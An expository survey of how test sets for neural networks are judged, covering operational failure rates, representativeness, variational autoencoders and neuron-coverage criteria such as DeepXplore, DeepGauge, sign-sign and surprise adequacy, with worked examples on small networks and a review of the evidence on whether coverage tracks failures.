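# Measuring how well test sets cover the inputs a neural network will meet in operation

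## What a test set has to cover, and why code coverage does not carry over

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that an algorithm fitted to examples, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Networks label photographs, detect obstacles in front of cars and trains, and flag malicious files. Before release, developers run a network on a test set, a collection of inputs whose correct outputs they know, and count how often it is right. This count measures accuracy only on those inputs. How well it predicts accuracy in use depends on how closely the test inputs resemble the ones the network will meet later. Since 2017, software engineers have proposed various ways to measure that resemblance, or a proxy for it.

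### Networks, activations and failures

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network as one large function composed of many small ones. The small functions are neurons, arranged in layers. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant) and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which gives zero for a negative sum and the sum itself otherwise. The activation function's output is the neuron's activation for a given input to the network. Training adjusts the weights, over many labelled examples, until the last layer's outputs are close to the correct ones.

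A toy network takes two-pixel images with brightnesses $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. Its two hidden neurons compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. The output neuron subtracts the second activation from the first. A positive result means "dog" and anything else means "cat". The image (0.8, 0.1) gives activations of 0.7 and 0, so the output is 0.7, which means "dog". The image (0.3, 0.9) gives activations of 0 and 0.2, so the output is −0.2, which means "cat".

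Developers expect a neural network to fail, meaning give a wrong output, on some inputs. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) describes these failures as in some sense intentional, because a network that fits its training examples too tightly tends to do worse on new inputs. It also calls testing a network without considering its operating context meaningless.

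### The operational distribution and the failure rate

The operating context enters the calculation as a probability distribution. Let $p(x)$ be the probability (for continuous inputs, the probability density) that the next input the network receives in actual use is $x$. This is the operational distribution. An explicit estimate of it, usually a list of input classes with a probability for each, is an operational profile, a notion that *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) credits to Musa's work of 1993 in software engineering. (Some papers, that one included, use "operational profile" for $p$ itself.)

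The operational failure rate $\lambda$ is the total probability of all the inputs on which the network is wrong:

$$\lambda = \int I(x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

Here $I(x)$ is 1 if the network fails on $x$ and 0 if it does not. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, defined the same quantity for ordinary programs as a sum over a list of possible inputs, and *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) still defines a learned model's failure probability this way. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) interprets $\lambda$ as the fraction of failures in an endless sequence of inputs drawn independently from $p$. The independence assumption is restrictive. For example, successive frames from a camera on a moving car look much alike, so failures may come in runs,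 and $\lambda$ does not measure how long those runs are.

Nobody can evaluate the integral directly, because $I(x)$ is unknown until someone labels $x$. A tester can instead draw $n$ inputs at random from operation, label them and count the correct outputs. The fraction that are correct is an unbiased estimate of the operational accuracy $\theta = 1 - \lambda$, with variance $\theta(1-\theta)/n$ (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021, *Operation is the hardest teacher*). If the true accuracy is 90.7% and the tester draws 1,000 inputs, the standard deviation is about 0.9 percentage points, and about 95% of such tests will give estimates between 88.9% and 92.5%.

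All of this depends on the sample being drawn from $p$. A larger $n$ reduces the random error but does not correct for a sample drawn from a different distribution.

In an example from *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), a developer promises a German customer that a cat-and-dog classifier will label 90% of camera images correctly. The classifier is right on 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The customer hires two testers, who each assemble 1,000 images, but the first collects mostly cats and the second mostly dogs. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so neither set matches the mix there.

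| Test images | Dogs labelled correctly | Cats labelled correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dogs, 900 cats | 85 | 855 | 94% |
| 900 dogs, 100 cats | 765 | 95 | 86% |
| 429 dogs, 571 cats (German ratio) | about 364 | about 543 | 90.7% |

The first tester passes the system and the second rejects it, although both tested the same network and counted correctly. Either could have got 90.7% by weighting the two per-class results by the classes' real shares, $\tfrac{3}{7}\cdot 85 + \tfrac{4}{7}\cdot 95$. For ordinary software, Frankl and colleagues state as a general rule that if testers select a test set in any way other than sampling from operation, its chance of hitting failures bears "no necessary relation" to the failure probability in use.

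The two testers' sets lack representativeness, the degree to which inputs appear in a test set in the same proportions as in operation. Even the third row is representative only if two assumptions hold. The first is that the 3:4 ratio of animals matches the ratio of images, since the failure rate depends on the share of images. A camera on a pavement will probably record more dogs than the ratio suggests because many cats stay indoors. The second is that the figures of 95% and 85% hold for cats and dogs as the customer's cameras show them. If the testers measured these figures on well-lit portraits, the estimate will be unreliable even if the ratio of species is correct.

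### Two jobs for one test set

A representative test set for a good network consists mostly of inputs that the network handles correctly, so it gives a developer few examples of what to improve. Frankl and colleagues distinguish two goals that testers pursue, often with the same tests. In debug testing, they look for defects to remove. In operational testing, they estimate the software's reliability by running it on inputs in the proportions they expect in use.

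Debug testing looks for what are usually called faults. A fault is the underlying weakness that causes a group of similar observable failures. For example, a classifier might tend to mistake dogs for cats at dusk. Frankl and colleagues doubt that faults can be defined precisely even for ordinary programs, because programmers identify a fault by the change that repairs it, and many different changes would repair the same failures. They instead use the term failure region for a set of failing inputs that some change fixes exactly. The problem is worse for neural networks because, as Wiesbrock points out, a classifier's mistake cannot be traced to a line of code, so a tester cannot locate and correct the error behind one mislabelled cat.

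The distinction between failures and faults is still useful. Pei and colleagues call the number of failures alone a poor measure of test quality in vision tasks, because tiny changes to one failing image can produce many more failing images with the same root cause. A test set with a thousand failures may therefore have exposed only one fault.

Frankl and colleagues also worked out when each kind of testing pays. Take a program with a single failure region. Inputs in operation fall into the region with probability $q$, debug tests fall into it with probability $d$, and the programmers repair it completely as soon as one test hits it. After $T$ tests the expected failure probability of the delivered program is

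$$q(1-d)^T \text{ with debug testing,} \qquad q(1-q)^T \text{ with operational testing.}$$

Debug testing is more likely to find the failure region whenever $d$ exceeds $q$. With $q = 0.001$, $d = 0.01$ and 300 tests, the debug tests find it about 95% of the time and the operational tests about 26% of the time. Debug tests do better because they favour inputs likely to fail, but for the same reason they give a poor estimate of the failure rate. About 1% of them will fail, which is ten times the true rate.

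When a program has several failure regions, the testing method that finds the most failures may not produce the most reliable program, because debug testers can spend their effort on regions that operation almost never reaches. When failures in use are extremely rare, Frankl and colleagues see debug testing as the only option that offers some hope of improving the program, though it cannot demonstrate that the program has improved.

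Guerriero and colleagues describe the same dilemma for neural networks, where testers have either suites that expose failures but do not represent operation, or representative suites that expose few failures. They add that networks are more exposed than ordinary software to changes in the operating context, because developers build them around a particular set of data. A test set that closely matches last year's inputs can overstate this year's accuracy. So even a tester who cares only about the failure rate has some reason to want varied inputs if the test set may not match operation. ISTQB, a body that certifies software testers, also lists the need for statistical approaches among the challenges in version 2.0 of its syllabus on testing AI systems.

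### Code coverage, and what happens to it in a network

Software testers used coverage criteria to judge the variety of their tests long before anyone applied these criteria to neural networks. A coverage criterion specifies what a test set should exercise, and coverage is the fraction that it does exercise. Statement coverage counts the program's statements. Branch coverage is stricter and counts the outcomes of its decisions, so full coverage requires each condition to be true at least once and false at least once. Suppose a program reads a number and flips its sign if it is negative. The single test −3 runs every statement but covers only half the branches, because the condition is never false.

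Pei and colleagues illustrate the use of such a report with a program that misbehaves only when its input is 0xdeadbeef. A random 32-bit number equals that value about once in 4.3 billion attempts, so random testing will almost never trigger the bug. A coverage report, however, will show a statement that no test has run, which a tester can inspect even without suspecting a bug. High coverage does not prove that a program is correct, since a statement can run correctly on one value and fail on another. In 1998, Frankl and colleagues called attempts to correlate structural coverage with software quality "at best preliminary".

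Code coverage depends on different inputs running different parts of the code. In a network, every input runs the same code, and *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) attributes the failure of the traditional structural criteria to this. The toy network performs the same additions, subtractions and comparisons with zero for every image. Even if a programmer had written the ReLU with an explicit condition, "if the sum is negative, return zero", the image (0.8, 0.1) alone would exercise both outcomes, because one hidden sum is 0.7 and the other is −0.1. A second image would add no coverage. Whatever separates dogs from cats lies in the weights and activations, which are data rather than code.

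Pei and colleagues measured line coverage on fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets: handwritten digits, everyday photographs, driving scenes, PDF files and Android apps. They ran ten randomly chosen test inputs through each network and recorded which lines of the Python code ran. Line coverage was 100% for all fifteen, and for most of them a single input was enough. On the same inputs, their own measure, neuron coverage, was between 0.3% and 33.1%. It counts the neurons whose activation rises above a threshold on at least one input. Neuron coverage could therefore still rise as testers added inputs, but these results don't show whether a rise is related to failures or to the inputs a network will meet in operation. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) write that the guided search for new tests assumes that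 testers are more likely to find errors when they explore more of a model's behaviour.

### Valid, out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs

Varied inputs are easy to produce if any arrangement of pixels counts, but most arrangements look like television static and no camera will ever record them. An input is valid if it belongs to the domain the developers trained the network to handle. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a blurred photograph of a dog is valid and a scanned tax form is not.

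An out-of-distribution input comes from a region where a reference distribution, usually that of the training data, has very little probability. In practice, such inputs are often treated as invalid, because a program can estimate probabilities more easily than it can determine what belongs to a domain. But being out of distribution is not the same as being invalid. A photograph of a dog whose breed is missing from the training data is a valid input but may well be out of distribution. Any filter also needs a cut-off. Dola and colleagues, for example, treat a test as feasible if its probability under a model of the inputs exceeds a threshold that the user sets.

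An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the network get it wrong. In a well-known case that Wiesbrock cites, a classifier labels an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon. The altered image usually looks the same as the original to a person. Adversarial examples are not natural inputs, meaning inputs that someone recorded from the world or plausibly could have. Unless somebody attacks the system, such images have almost no probability under the operational distribution, so failures on them add almost nothing to $\lambda$, though they may still point to a fault.

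### The variational autoencoder

Judging whether an image is probable requires a model of how images are distributed. A table of frequencies is impractical because even a small black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 dimensions. Testing researchers have adopted one such model, the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013).

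A plain autoencoder has an encoder network that compresses an input into a few numbers and a decoder network that rebuilds the input from them. Training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so the space of compressed numbers, the latent space, can take any shape. A VAE adds a probabilistic model of how inputs are generated. The model first draws a latent vector $z$ from a fixed distribution, the prior, which is normally a standard normal in every dimension (mean 0, standard deviation 1). It then draws the input $x$ from a distribution $p(x|z)$ whose parameters the decoder computes from $z$.

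For an input $x$, the encoder estimates which latent vectors could have produced it. It outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each latent dimension, which define a distribution $q(z|x)$ over those vectors. To sample from this distribution, the program draws random noise $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal and computes $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$. Because all the randomness is in $\varepsilon$, the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in $\mu$ or $\sigma$ would affect the result and adjust the encoder's weights accordingly.

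Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over the training inputs:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds $x$ well. The second subtracts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's output distribution is from the prior. For normal distributions, it has the closed form $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$ in each latent dimension.

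Suppose a VAE with one latent dimension receives the toy image (0.8, 0.1), and the encoder outputs $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. The KL term is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.25 - 1 + 1.386)$, about 0.82. A noise draw of 0.4 gives $z = 1.2$, which the decoder maps to, say, (0.7, 0.2). If $p(x|z)$ is a normal distribution around that output with variance 1, the log density of the original image is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(0.01 + 0.01) - \ln 2\pi$, or about −1.85. Subtracting the KL term gives an $\mathcal{L}$ of about −2.67 for this draw. The KL term would be zero if the encoder output $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every image, but then $z$ would carry no information about the image and the decoder could not reconstruct it, so training balances the two terms.

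A tester would like to know the likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to $x$. Computing it exactly means integrating over every possible $z$, which is intractable for all but simple decoders. Kingma and Welling show that $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and that the gap equals the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution over $z$ and the true one for that input. A low $\mathcal{L}(x)$ can therefore mean that the input is improbable, or only that the encoder handles it badly.

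Dola and colleagues trained a VAE with six latent dimensions on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes in images of 64 by 64 pixels, and varied one dimension at a time. Five of the dimensions appeared to control horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape, the same five factors that the designers of dSprites used to build it. The sixth followed the standard normal almost exactly (a KL divergence of 0.0014), and changing it had no visible effect. Nobody has a list of such factors for ordinary photographs, and Dola and colleagues knew of no accurate method for counting or identifying the features in a latent space.

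## Neuron coverage and the criteria built on it, from 2017

Neuron coverage is statement coverage with neurons in place of statements. Pei and colleagues proposed it in *DeepXplore* on the assumption that each neuron tends to detect its own feature of the input. If no test activates a neuron, they reasoned, part of what the network learned has gone untried. For a network with neurons $N$, a test set $T$ and a threshold $t$ that the tester picks,

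$$NC(T,t)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ out(n,x)>t\ \text{ for at least one } x\in T\}|}{|N|}$$

where $out(n,x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$. Pei and colleagues print "for all $x$" in their own formula, but in their experiments one input is enough to cover a neuron, and *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states the condition with "there exists".

### Six neurons and a threshold

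Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, use a network small enough to compute most of the criteria by hand. It takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and has two hidden layers of three ReLU neurons each:

$$a_1=\max(0,\,4x_1+x_2),\quad a_2=\max(0,\,-2x_2),\quad a_3=\max(0,\,x_2-x_1)$$

$$b_1=\max(0,\,2a_1-7a_2+a_3),\quad b_2=\max(0,\,3a_1+6a_2-5a_3),\quad b_3=\max(0,\,-a_1+4a_2+9a_3)$$

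The first five inputs below are theirs. Suppose A, B and C are the training data and P, Q and R are the tests.

| Input | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| B (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| C (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| P (0.1, −0.1) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Q (0.1, 0.5) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
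| R (0.8, 0) | 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 0 |

Input P covers four of the six neurons (67%) with a threshold of 0, but only $b_2$ (17%) with a threshold of 0.75.

Pei and colleagues rescale activations when layers work in different ranges. For each input and each layer, they subtract the layer's smallest activation and divide by the gap between the largest and the smallest. On P the first layer becomes (1, 0.67, 0) and the second (0, 1, 0.24), so at a threshold of 0.75 the input now covers two neurons. The most active neuron in a layer always gets a 1 (unless all are equal), so almost any input covers at least one neuron per layer, however weakly the layer responds. In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) similarly object that a scaled value of 0.3 means something different on every input. They also found that neurons differ widely in their usual output, so any common threshold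 is trivial to exceed for some neurons and out of reach for others.

The threshold matters just as much on real networks. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran the 10,000 MNIST test images of handwritten digits through LeNet-1, a small digit classifier. Neuron coverage was 100% at a threshold of 0, 61.9% at 0.2, 31.0% at 0.5 and 23.8% at 0.75. For ResNet20, a larger network that labels small colour photographs, coverage fell from 99.2% at 0.5 to 14.0% at 0.75.

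### Ranges, extremes and rankings

Ma and colleagues replaced the shared threshold with a separate range for each neuron, from its lowest activation on the training data, $low_n$, to its highest, $high_n$. Three of their criteria use these ranges.

For k-multisection neuron coverage, the tester cuts each neuron's range into $k$ equal sections and counts the sections that at least one test reaches:

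$$KMNC=\frac{\sum_{n\in N}(\text{sections of } n \text{ reached})}{k\,|N|}$$

Neuron boundary coverage concerns activations outside the training range. Let $U$ be the number of neurons that some test pushes above $high_n$ and $L$ the number that some test pushes below $low_n$. Then

$$NBC=\frac{U+L}{2|N|},\qquad SNAC=\frac{U}{|N|}$$

where SNAC, strong neuron activation coverage, considers only the upper end.

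Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the $k$ most active in their layer on at least one test. It does not use the activation ranges. Ma and colleagues also count top-k patterns, the distinct combinations of top-k neurons across all layers.

In the six-neuron network, the training inputs give ranges of 0 to 1 for $a_1$ and $a_3$, 0 to 2 for $a_2$, 0 to 3 for $b_1$, 0 to 12 for $b_2$ and 0 to 8 for $b_3$. Setting $k=2$ splits each range in half, giving twelve sections. The activations for input P fall in the lower half of all six ranges. Q adds coverage of the upper halves for $a_1$ and $b_1$. R adds coverage of the upper half for $b_2$ and pushes $a_1$ and $b_1$ past their training maxima.

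| Criterion | Tests P and Q | Tests P, Q and R |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, $t=0$ | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| 2-multisection coverage | 8/12 | 9/12 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0/12 | 2/12 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 0/6 | 2/6 |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 3/6 | 3/6 |

If every neuron is a ReLU whose training minimum is zero, boundary coverage cannot exceed 50%, because no neuron can output a value below its minimum. Ma and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments, where strong activation coverage was usually higher than boundary coverage.

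Adding a thousand more copies of P to the test set would not change any number in the table. These criteria measure whether a test set reaches a region, not how often, so a set with 900 cats and 100 dogs can score the same as one with 100 cats and 900 dogs. None of these scores can therefore be used to judge how representative a test set is.

### Pairs of neurons

Sun and colleagues started from modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a criterion that NASA developed for safety-critical software. For example, a program might open a valve when ($p$ or $q$) and $r$. Two tests, (false, true, false) and (true, false, true), with values in the order $p$, $q$, $r$, make each condition both true and false and produce both outcomes. MC/DC also requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own. A third test, (false, false, true), shows this for $p$, because it differs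 from the second test only in $p$ and the valve stays shut. A fourth test, (false, true, true), opens the valve. It differs from the third test only in $q$ and from the first only in $r$, so it shows the same for those two conditions.

Sun and colleagues treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. A neuron is on if its weighted sum is zero or more and off otherwise. Two inputs satisfy sign-sign coverage for a pair of neurons in adjacent layers if both neurons switch from one input to the other and no other neuron in the earlier layer switches. The score is the share of such pairs that the test set covers.

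The six-neuron network has nine pairs made up of one neuron from each hidden layer. From input A to input B, $a_1$ switches off as its weighted sum falls from 0.4 to −1, while $a_2$ stays on (0 and 2) and $a_3$ stays off (−0.1 and −1). In the next layer $b_1$ switches off and $b_3$ switches on, so A and B cover two of the nine pairs, ($a_1$, $b_1$) and ($a_1$, $b_3$). The tests P, Q and R have full neuron coverage but cover none of the pairs, because $a_2$ and $a_3$ both switch between P and Q, both switch back between Q and R, and no first-layer neuron switches between P and R. Sun and colleagues prove that full sign-sign coverage implies that every hidden neuron is on for some test. P, Q and R are a counterexample to the converse.

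Three variants allow for a large change in a neuron's value that doesn't switch the neuron on or off. The tester decides what counts as large, for example at least a doubling or halving.

- In value-sign coverage, the earlier layer changes in value only, and the later neuron switches. From P to R, $a_1$ grows from 0.3 to 3.2 and $b_1$ comes on.
- In sign-value coverage, one earlier neuron switches alone, and the later neuron changes only in value. From B to P, $a_1$ comes on and $b_2$ drops from 12 to 2.1.
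- In value-value coverage nothing switches. From C to Q, $b_3$ falls from 8 to 2.7.

These criteria take a lot of computation. One of the digit classifiers that Sun and colleagues trained has hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons. That is 152 neurons but 2,860 pairs of neurons in adjacent layers, and 10,000 tests form about 50 million pairs of inputs to check. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) left sign-sign coverage out of its main comparison because of the computation required.

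### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, objected that counting neurons discards how far an activation lies from those produced by the training data. They instead score how unusual each input is, using its activation trace, which is the list of activations the input produces in a chosen set of neurons.

Likelihood-based surprise estimates how densely the training traces cluster around the new one. Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve $K$ on each of the $m$ training traces and averages their heights at the new trace:

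$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}K\big(trace(x)-trace(x_i)\big),\qquad LSA(x)=-\log \hat f(x)$$

With $a_1$ alone as the trace, the training values are 0.4, 0 and 1. If the bell curves have a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimated density at Q, where $a_1$ is 0.9, is 0.47 and the surprise is 0.75. At R, where $a_1$ is 3.2, the density is about 0.000017 and the surprise is 11.0. The surprise at P is 0.54.

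Distance-based surprise works only for classifiers. It is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace that the network puts in the same class, divided by the distance from that training trace to the nearest one in any other class. Suppose the trace is ($a_1$, $a_2$, $a_3$) and the network assigns A, C, Q and R to one class and B to another. The nearest training trace to Q in its class is that of C, 0.61 away, and C is 2.45 from B, so the surprise of Q is 0.25. C is also the nearest to R, 2.42 away, so the surprise of R is 0.99.

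To turn surprise into coverage, the tester picks an upper bound, divides the scale below it into equal buckets and reports the share of buckets that contain at least one test. With a bound of 12 and four buckets, P and Q fall into the first and R into the fourth, so likelihood-based surprise coverage is 50%. The scale needs a bound because an input can be arbitrarily surprising; Kim and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign shown to a classifier of animal photographs. High surprise coverage requires tests at every level of surprise, but most inputs in operation would probably fall into the lowest buckets. The score also depends on the training data, which may differ from the inputs the network meets in operation.

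### Using coverage to generate tests

Pei and colleagues built *DeepXplore* to search for new inputs that raise neuron coverage. A user supplies several networks for the same task and some unlabelled seed inputs on which they agree. The program picks one network $F_j$ at random and one neuron $n$ that no test has activated yet, and changes the seed so as to increase

$$\sum_{k\ne j}F_k(x)[c]\;-\;\lambda_1 F_j(x)[c]\;+\;\lambda_2\,out(n,x)$$

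Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to $c$, the class that all of them chose for the seed. The first two terms push $F_j$ to disagree with the others, and the third pushes neuron $n$ towards activation. Every term is differentiable, so the program can calculate which small change to each pixel raises the total fastest, make the change and repeat until the networks disagree. No human label is needed, because when the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong. Constraints keep the changes plausible. In one setting the program may only brighten or darken the whole image, and in another it may only add small black rectangles that imitate dirt on a lens. From 2,000 seeds per run, it found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements, depending on the network.

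*DeepTest* tests a single driving network. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the method checks whether the network behaves the same way when a camera image is transformed, for example to imitate different weather. Other transformations shift, rotate, blur or brighten the image. Neuron coverage guides the search, which keeps combinations of transformations that activate new neurons and adds further transformations to them. A large change in the steering angle counts as a failure, because the road in the picture has not changed.

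*TensorFuzz*, a 2018 tool by Augustus Odena and Ian Goodfellow, borrows from fuzzing, in which a program feeds software random variations of known inputs and keeps the ones that trigger new behaviour. TensorFuzz keeps a mutated input for further mutation if its activation vector is farther than a set distance from every stored vector. If that distance is 1, the vector is the first layer's activations, and only A's vector is stored, the tool would discard P (0.22 away) and keep R (2.8 away).

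Sun and colleagues use an exact method for smaller networks. Once every ReLU neuron's on or off state is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear-programming solver can find the nearest input that satisfies a given requirement. Suppose the requirement is to start from A and switch off $a_1$ while leaving $a_2$ and $a_3$ as they are. The solver finds the smallest possible change to either number that makes $4x_1+x_2$ negative. The input reaches the boundary at (0.02, −0.08), and just beyond it $b_1$ switches off as well, so the new input and A together cover the pair ($a_1$, $b_1$).

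### The evidence first offered

Pei and colleagues compared neuron coverage with line coverage on ten inputs. They also measured the neuron coverage of the complete MNIST test set at a threshold of 0.75. Its 10,000 images covered 57.7% of the neurons in LeNet-1, 76.4% in LeNet-4 and 83.6% in LeNet-5. The complete test set of PDF files covered 100% of the neurons in the malware detectors.

The digit figures show that neuron coverage is harder to saturate than code coverage, but not that the test set is inadequate. All three networks label over 98% of these images correctly, and the figures don't show whether any legible digit could activate the remaining neurons. The percentages also depend on the network and probably on the software that computes them. Usman and colleagues got 23.8% on the same images at the same threshold, using a separately trained copy of LeNet-1 that labeled 90.6% of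 the images correctly. Their boundary coverage for LeNet-1 was 0.87%, whereas Ma and colleagues had reported 43.3%.

Pei and colleagues showed that the neurons an input activates depend partly on its type. In LeNet-5, an image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit had an average of 74.2 active neurons in common, and two images of different digits had 45.9. A test set with several kinds of digit will therefore tend to cover more neurons than a set with one.

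They also tested whether the coverage term improves the search by running *DeepXplore* on 2,000 MNIST seeds with $\lambda_2=1$ and then with $\lambda_2=0$. Across three runs, the term raised neuron coverage by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. It also increased diversity by 7% to 30%, which they defined as the average pixel difference between a generated image and its seed. In this experiment the program could only brighten or darken the whole image, so higher diversity means a larger change in brightness and is weak evidence that the program found more kinds of fault.

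*DeepGauge* made the other early argument, that coverage rises when a test set gains inputs the network gets wrong. Ma and colleagues recorded neuron ranges on the 60,000 MNIST training images and measured coverage on the 10,000 test images. They then added 10,000 adversarial examples, using four attack methods, and measured again. For LeNet-4 and JSMA, an attack that alters a few influential pixels, coverage changed as follows.

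| Criterion | Test set | Test set plus adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection, $k=10{,}000$ | 39.7% | 52.3% |
| Neuron boundary | 9.1% | 16.2% |
| Strong neuron activation | 13.5% | 27.7% |
| Top-1 neuron | 62.2% | 66.2% |
| Top-1 patterns (count) | 787 | 1,395 |

On ResNet-50, a network with about 94,000 neurons that labels everyday photographs, another attack raised boundary coverage from 4.1% to 11.5%. Plain neuron coverage hardly changed on any network at any of the four thresholds tested, and the researchers concluded that it cannot distinguish ordinary test data from adversarial examples.

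But the larger test set had twice as many images. With 10,000 images and 10,000 sections, a neuron reaches full coverage only if every image lands in a different section, so some of the gain in k-multisection coverage would come from any 10,000 extra images. A fairer comparison would add ordinary digits to one set and adversarial ones to the other. Adding 10,000 images made with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that will fool the network, left strong activation coverage unchanged on LeNet-4 and LeNet-5. Ma and colleagues caution that higher coverage does not necessarily mean new defects.

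Kim and colleagues repeated the exercise in steps, adding 1,000 adversarial images from each of five attacks to the MNIST test set. Likelihood-based surprise coverage rose from 29.5% to 62.0%, distance-based surprise coverage from 46.0% to 72.3%, strong activation coverage from 10.9% to 57.3%, and neuron coverage from 42.7% to 45.5%. The researchers took the agreement among most of the criteria as a sign that surprise coverage measures input diversity, but it could equally mean that all of these criteria react to the same unusual activations.

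Their evidence about single inputs is more direct. Among ordinary test images, the network was less accurate on those with high surprise. Given an adversarial digit and an ordinary one, distance-based surprise would be higher for the adversarial digit 97% to 99% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, this figure was between 72% and 93% when they used all neurons. The results also depended on the choice of layer. Likelihood-based surprise from the last hidden layer of the digit network was higher for Carlini–Wagner images than for ordinary ones only 38% of the time, worse than guessing.

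To test the pairwise criteria, Sun and colleagues trained ten digit classifiers and generated tests with the linear-programming solver. The tests reached 86.7% to 100% sign-sign coverage, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial, meaning the classifier gave two close inputs different labels. The solver minimises the distance between the two inputs, much as an adversarial attack does, so these rates don't isolate the effect of the coverage target.

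Almost all of this early evidence uses adversarial or synthetic inputs in place of failures in operation. Adversarial examples hardly ever occur in operation without an attacker. From 2019 researchers began to test whether coverage tracks failures more generally. The 2020 study that set sign-sign coverage aside because of the computation it needs did measure it in a small side experiment, and found that it fell as the share of adversarial inputs rose (a correlation of −0.54).

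### Where the criteria stand

Researchers have continued to propose activation-based criteria. *Themis* (2024) lists several: DeepCT counts combinations of neurons within a layer, DeepPath follows chains of connected neurons through successive layers, and Neuron Path Coverage is meant to follow the network's decision logic. The survey of coverage-guided testing by Guo and colleagues also cites CoCoFuzzing, which applies such testing to networks that process program code. Usman and colleagues built DNNCov, a tool that reports how many tests cover each neuron or section, not only whether any test does. They argue that a few activations may not be enough to expose a neuron's different behaviours. Two test sets with equal coverage can have quite different counts, but the counts still give no information about the inputs the network will meet in operation.

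Safety standards for ordinary software give structural coverage a formal role. Sun, Huang and colleagues note in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* that DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires MC/DC for function bodies. Usman and colleagues expect certification procedures to adopt structural criteria for networks more readily than other kinds, because structural criteria resemble established ones. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 technical report on testing AI-based systems, includes neuron coverage and sign-sign coverage among its white-box measures. The report gives guidance but sets no requirements, so these measures have a much weaker formal status than MC/DC has in aviation.

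Testers have had trouble running the criteria. Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026), in *ADEPT*, describe implementations that need different preparation and software, depend on broken packages or were never public. They cite interviews in which industrial practitioners reported the same difficulties. Their toolkit, ADEPT, computes neuron coverage, the *DeepGauge* criteria and both forms of surprise adequacy for Keras models through one command-line interface. It also computes coverage of a learned latent space, coverage of the boundaries between classes, and the mutation score, which is the share of deliberately altered copies of a network that a test set can tell apart from the original. Its list of supported metrics does not include the sign-sign family.

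ADEPT stores intermediate results such as neuron ranges and reports the settings with each score, which should make disagreements like the one between the two boundary figures for LeNet-1 easier to trace. A tester still has to choose the layers, the threshold and the fraction of training data used to compute the ranges. Kao and colleagues give default values for these settings but don't test which metric best predicts a network's failures.

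## Tests of whether neuron coverage tracks failures or natural inputs, from 2019

Ma et al. and Kim et al. showed in 2018 that adding adversarial examples to a test set raises its coverage. Their results did not establish whether a test set with higher coverage exposes more failures, or whether the inputs that raise coverage resemble those the network will meet in operation. Researchers studied both questions in 2019 and 2020.

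The short paper *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reported an early, preliminary exploration of criteria such as k-multisection coverage, which divide the space of possible activations into small cells. It found adversarial examples throughout that space, while the available natural samples were very sparse. It concluded that the failures earlier papers had credited to high coverage probably came from the search for adversarial inputs instead.

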